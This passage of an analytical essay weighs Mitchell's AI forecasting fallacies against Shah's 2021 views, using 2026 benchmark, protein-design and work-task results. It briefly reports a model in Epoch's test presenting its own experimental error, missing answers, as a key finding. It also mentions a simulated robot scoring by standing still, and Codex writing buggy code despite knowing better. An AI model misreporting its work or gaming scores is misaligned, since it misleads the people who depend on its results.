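The choice of test also matters. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues compared 55 models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and found that six different models came top on at least one task. They also noted that seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve working out how pieces of text relate to each other, which probably favours some designs over others. Shah wasn't convinced that the choice of tasks introduced much bias, since tasks that test different skills ought to produce different rankings, but he thought people should keep such problems in mind when interpreting progress. The detail about GLUE supports Mitchell's argument more than the SuperGLUE rankings do, because GLUE is named as a test of "General Language Understanding" but consists mostly of one type of task.

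In issue 155 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah described BASALT, a competition he helped design to improve on older tests. Programs do tasks such as building a waterfall in the game Minecraft and taking a scenic picture of it, and human judges compare the results. One of his complaints about older tests was that a simulated robot called Hopper could earn 1,000 points by standing still. He thought human judges and open-ended tasks would make it harder for a program to score well without doing what people wanted. Mitchell could reasonably count this as agreement with her.

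Forecasts based on loss don't avoid the problem entirely. People still have to interpret the loss, usually by comparing it with test results. Lukas Finnveden, for example, compared loss with GPT-3's benchmark scores to extrapolate to later models, in work covered by the Alignment Newsletter. If any benchmark in the comparison is badly named, the fallacy returns. Even the "human level" of 0.7 bits is a bit of a wishful mnemonic, because it means predicting text about as well as people do, but readers may well take it to mean thinking as well as people do.

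Shah's own wording once caused this kind of trouble. The Codex researchers had found that if a user's code contained subtle bugs, the model tended to write more buggy code, even though it could write correct code. The effect was worse in larger models. Shah commented that dangerous AI systems would likewise "know" how to do what people want but wouldn't be "motivated" to do it. In the comments on issue 157 of the Alignment Newsletter, a reader objected that this made Codex sound like an agent with goals. Shah answered that he had only meant that it wasn't motivated to help, and that it's perfectly reasonable to say Google Maps "knows" about traffic.

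The finding that buggy input leads to buggy output, more so in larger models, stays the same if we apply McDermott's test and replace "motivated" with a meaningless label like G0034. The word therefore didn't weaken the evidence, but it did confuse a careful reader, which is part of Mitchell's complaint.

### What a body is worth

Shah's 2021 opinions on scaling don't discuss embodiment, so this part of the reply is mostly analysis. How Mitchell's last fallacy affects a forecast depends on what the body contributes to intelligence.

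A body might just be a very good source of training data. A system without one would then need more data or compute to reach the same level, so it would arrive later. If it needed 100 times as much compute, the delay would be about three years, assuming compute grows fourfold each year. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum took Mitchell's argument in roughly this way and gave it some weight, but concluded that it shows at most that building a mind without a body is harder, not impossible.

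The forecast fails completely only if a body contributes something that no amount of computation can replace. Mitchell doesn't really argue that it does, and her conclusion is much more cautious.

The delay formula assumes that developers can speed up training by using more processors, but a robot learning to handle real objects has to wait for them to fall. Developers could use thousands of robots at once or simulate the world. But simulation takes extra compute, which Cotra's evolution anchor doesn't include. The anchor leaves out the animals' environment, which evolution didn't have to simulate. This seems like Mitchell's best answer to anyone who treats that anchor as a safe upper limit.

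Acting on the world doesn't always require a body. Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built a program called EMPA that learns simple video games about as fast as people do. It keeps track of which rules the game might have and makes objects collide to find out which are right. Its designers built in the concepts of objects, agents, physics and goals that it needs to do this. Shah called it a great example of Lake's approach. A commenter replied that the designers had hard-coded a great deal and tuned the program to their own games, and that its methods would be far too slow on real Atari games. Shah admitted that he should perhaps have stressed this more, but he was sympathetic to the idea that programs would need less built-in knowledge over time. EMPA is decent evidence for Mitchell's view that basic knowledge of objects and agents matters, and some evidence that a program can use such knowledge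 without a body.

Even with a clear experimental result about bodies, forecasters might not know whether to expect AGI sooner or later. Shah faced the same problem in July 2022 with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that outperformed Gopher with the same training compute, a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. In issue 173 of the Alignment Newsletter, he explained that anyone extrapolating from recent progress should now expect AGI sooner, because the same compute went further. But Cotra's method starts with a network of roughly fixed size, and the result meant that such a network needed more data, and therefore more compute, than she had assumed. Changing only that assumption would make her model give a later date. Shah thought it might be right to leave the rest of the model alone and accept the later date.

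The same could happen with embodiment. If somebody showed that experience from robots makes networks learn much better, a person following the trend would probably shorten their forecast, while a person using anchors might lengthen theirs to account for the cost of collecting that experience. Muehlhauser's complaint that sceptics don't give numbers is fair, but here Mitchell would have to give both the size of her number and the part of the model it belongs in.

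## What AI systems since 2021 show about the four fallacies

Mitchell's paper came out less than a year after GPT-3. Some results from AI systems since then are evidence about whether the reasoning she criticizes is bad. Others are evidence only about when AI will arrive, because people can reason badly and still predict too late a date.

### One model for many jobs

Deep Blue's success at chess was a poor guide to the rest of AI. The leading models of 2026 are much broader, and they have begun to do work that scientists used to leave to specialized systems. Protein design, for example, requires choosing a three-dimensional shape and then finding a chain of amino acids that will fold into it. OpenAI trained a special model, GPT-4b micro, on protein data for its earlier work, described in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. In November 2026 the company reported, in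 *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code.

OpenAI's laboratory results in protein design are good but limited. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to one of five targets, and 35 of the 322 designs that OpenAI tested did so. That success rate, 10.9 percent, is lower than the 19 percent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized program. Specialized models also supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. GPT-6 did better at redesigning molecules that already worked. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 attached to their targets. An unreleased OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7 percent to 27.8 percent on a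 computer-scored design test, but nobody has confirmed that result in a laboratory.

So general models haven't replaced the specialized ones here, though they've come surprisingly close for systems that OpenAI didn't build for biology. This matters for the fallacy because Dreyfus's monkey could only climb, while a forecaster who extrapolates from GPT-6 is starting with a system that can also write software and prove theorems.

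Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that these abilities don't all lie on a single scale. To rank every system on one, somebody would have to list the kinds of task that matter, decide how much each one counts, and combine the scores. Another list with other weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different ranking.

The problem is easy to see in a well-known formula for intelligence, which Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed with Marcus Hutter in 2007. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, write it as

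Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

where V_μ^π is how well the agent π does in environment μ, and w_μ is the weight given to that environment. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is that there is no non-arbitrary way to choose the weights.

The choice already affects rankings. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, which Lee broke down in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so someone who cares mainly about software would reverse the order.

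This probably weakens forecasts less than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument might suggest. If a new model is at least as good as its predecessor at everything and better at something, its combined score rises under any set of positive weights. The weights matter when two models have different strengths, and they matter a great deal when a forecaster must decide what score counts as AGI. A forecaster can therefore defend the claim that AI is improving across the board, but will have trouble defending any particular estimate of how far it is from AGI.

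Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, sometimes within the same field. They conclude that a silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since people have blind spots too, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show ability beyond such tests.

### Hard proofs and easy pictures

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. That same month, researchers at Google published a test in which models count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and several leading models got it wrong.

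In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 544 such questions to 18 models. The top five answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and checked whether a model stayed right across variants and repeated tries. By that standard, the top five averaged 85.8 percent. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. But the lower figure is the relevant one for an employer who wants to leave a machine unsupervised.

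Seventy-three percent of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with these errors than with errors on text.

Kelly and colleagues started with failures that people had shared on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and the failure would look absurd. Because they selected for failures, the test doesn't measure how often models fail at ordinary tasks. The selection is less likely to explain why the errors were concentrated in vision, since questions about text had to pass the same filter, although the mix of questions will have had some effect.

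Other tests from 2026 found the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks of intuitive visual reasoning. It attributed 53 percent to misperceiving the picture, 41 percent to missing what the picture only implied, such as a hidden object or a person's motive, and only 5 percent to errors in abstract reasoning. The missed implications look a lot like failures of what Mitchell calls common sense. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions checked for ambiguity and for shortcuts through text, also found consistent weaknesses on things people do easily.

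The widest gap between people and models is in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems (11 percent), and Claude Fable 5, which is very strong at reasoning and coding, solved 3 (4 percent). The test dates from July, and newer models have since replaced both, so the gap may already be smaller.

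People's advantage over AI has held up much less well on easy questions posed in text. SimpleBench consists of more than 200 questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, on which nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent. The SimpleBench team used to claim on its website that these people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9 percent, but it has since crossed out that claim.

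This is good evidence that Mitchell was right about the second fallacy. Anyone who judged difficulty by human effort would have expected machines to count mugs long before they could prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the same evidence supports Ngo's comment on her paper that research mathematics might be easier for machines than it looks. Moravec's paradox gave no reason to expect AI to be late at everything, and AI became good at mathematics earlier than most people expected.

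### What a score of 65 percent means

Mitchell objects to names like "reading comprehension" for tests that may measure something much narrower. One remedy is to give models actual work instead of questions meant to represent it. Epoch AI did this with its own jobs. In the October round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research articles and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

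The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this a failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their word limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

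A score of 65 percent also doesn't mean that a model is 65 percent of the way to replacing the employee, since it may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. Even if the requirements were equally hard, the model's usefulness wouldn't rise in proportion to its score. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all ten is s^10, which is about 1 percent when s is 65 percent, 14 percent when s is 82 percent, and 60 percent when s is 95 percent. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can improve for years while remaining almost useless to an employer, then become useful quite quickly.

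Something like this may be happening. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

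Results on the Remote Labor Index are less discouraging. The index measures how often an agent's work on freelance projects that clients had paid for is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

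Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months, a very large increase, yet AI completed none of the tasks in Epoch's set. The two tests probably measure different things. A freelance client describes a self-contained job, whereas an Epoch employee has to work out which finding is interesting and what the house style implies. Because the index covers only projects that a client can hand over in one piece, someone who concluded from its name that AI can now do two-fifths of remote work would be making the mistake Mitchell warned about.

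Researchers have at least become better at catching misleading scores. Epoch tested models on Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy game, but worried that they knew it from their training data, so it also tested them on this year's sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which suggests that it hadn't just memorized the first game. Top human players win about 95 percent. Epoch also reviews other people's benchmarks. In October it judged one sound and three flawed, and it couldn't judge four others because they came with too little information.

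The name people argue about most now is "AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, where AGI means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. The definition is sensible, but much narrower than one that includes the robot housekeeper Mitchell had in mind. Whether a forecast of AGI comes true can depend on which of the two definitions its author meant.

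This evidence supports Mitchell on the fallacy, because the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness is large. But it doesn't support a late date for advanced AI, because scores on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of work that clients had paid for, have risen very quickly.

### Thinking without a body

None of the systems that proved theorems or designed proteins in 2026 had a body. This counts heavily against the strongest reading of Mitchell's fourth fallacy, that a machine needs a body to reach the highest levels of human thought. She never quite said that, and she could fairly answer that the models learned indirectly from embodied experience, through text written by people with bodies. But if that is enough for research mathematics, a forecaster needn't wait for robots before expecting large effects on science.

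The protein work shows a limit to this borrowing. GPT-6 could propose a protein, but testing whether it attached to anything took two rounds of laboratory experiments with the company Onava.

The best recent evidence for Mitchell's side is probably models' failures on visual tasks. Supporters of embodied cognition have long argued that animals see actively, by moving their eyes and head to find out more. *An Exam for Active Observers* includes tasks that involve scanning a picture or tracing a path through it, and models do very badly at these. Still, the people who scored 96 percent only had to look at pictures, and a program can zoom in on part of an image without physically moving. The results fit the view that perception needs some kind of action, but they don't show that it needs a body.

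Self-driving cars, Mitchell's opening example, are mostly evidence about the timing of predictions. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. The people who promised such cars to everyone by 2020 were badly wrong, but the task was possible and didn't require a machine with a human body or emotions.

### The record of the forecasts

Over the past couple of years, people have expected AI progress too late, not too soon as Mitchell's title implies. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, had missed by the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace. Todd himself expected faster progress than most people did. He had predicted that models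 would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

Company leaders were the exception and were slightly too optimistic. They are also the people Mitchell quotes most readily, which may partly explain why her examples all err in that direction.

Eighteen months is a short period, and Todd's result doesn't make the forecasts of the 1960s any less wrong. Forecasts about benchmarks are also the easiest to score, so the record may make AI look best where Mitchell's third fallacy matters most. But a reader who took "harder than we think" as advice to add years to everyone's forecasts would have predicted badly.

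Mitchell cited Shane Legg's prediction that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s as an example of optimism. Going by his own later estimate, it didn't. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he put the chance of a minimal form of AGI before 2028 at 65 percent. If that happens, his prediction will have been off by a few years, though minimal AGI may not be what he originally meant by passing the human level. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast has still not come true after more than sixty years. Mitchell's paper treats both men as examples of the same overconfidence, but Legg's mistake is much less serious.

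### Mitchell and Shah since 2021

Mitchell doesn't seem to have changed her mind about scale. Oldenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 article of hers among works arguing that larger models alone are unlikely to produce humanlike cognition. The visual tests support her view somewhat, and the mathematics doesn't refute it, because a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis without thinking like a person. But the mathematics does make whether AI thinks like a person a less urgent question for anyone forecasting its effects, since they can ask what a system will do without settling that question.

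Shah's side has become more confident. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a 2025 Google DeepMind statement, which Shah and Legg helped write, that AGI "could be here within the coming years". AGI there means AI at least as capable as people at *most* cognitive tasks, so an AGI could still fail at some easy ones. Shah is also first author of the company's longer paper on its approach to AGI safety, which uses the working assumption that progress will continue within the current paradigm. Later that year he co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues, which uses a single scale of capability.

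Oldenburg and colleagues distinguish "realists", who think intelligence is one capacity that all systems have to some degree, from "pluralists", who think it is many capacities that can't be added up. Realists see a scaling law as evidence of convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists see a model getting better at particular benchmarks. Realists tend to use a single scale, but a forecaster can use one because it predicts well, without believing that it measures anything real.

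The failures on pictures may be the best test of whose view of scaling is right. If larger models built in much the same way soon count regions and trace paths as well as people do, Mitchell will lose one of her best remaining examples. If that takes a new kind of design, she can argue that something fundamental was missing, though Shah can reply that the new design only saved compute.
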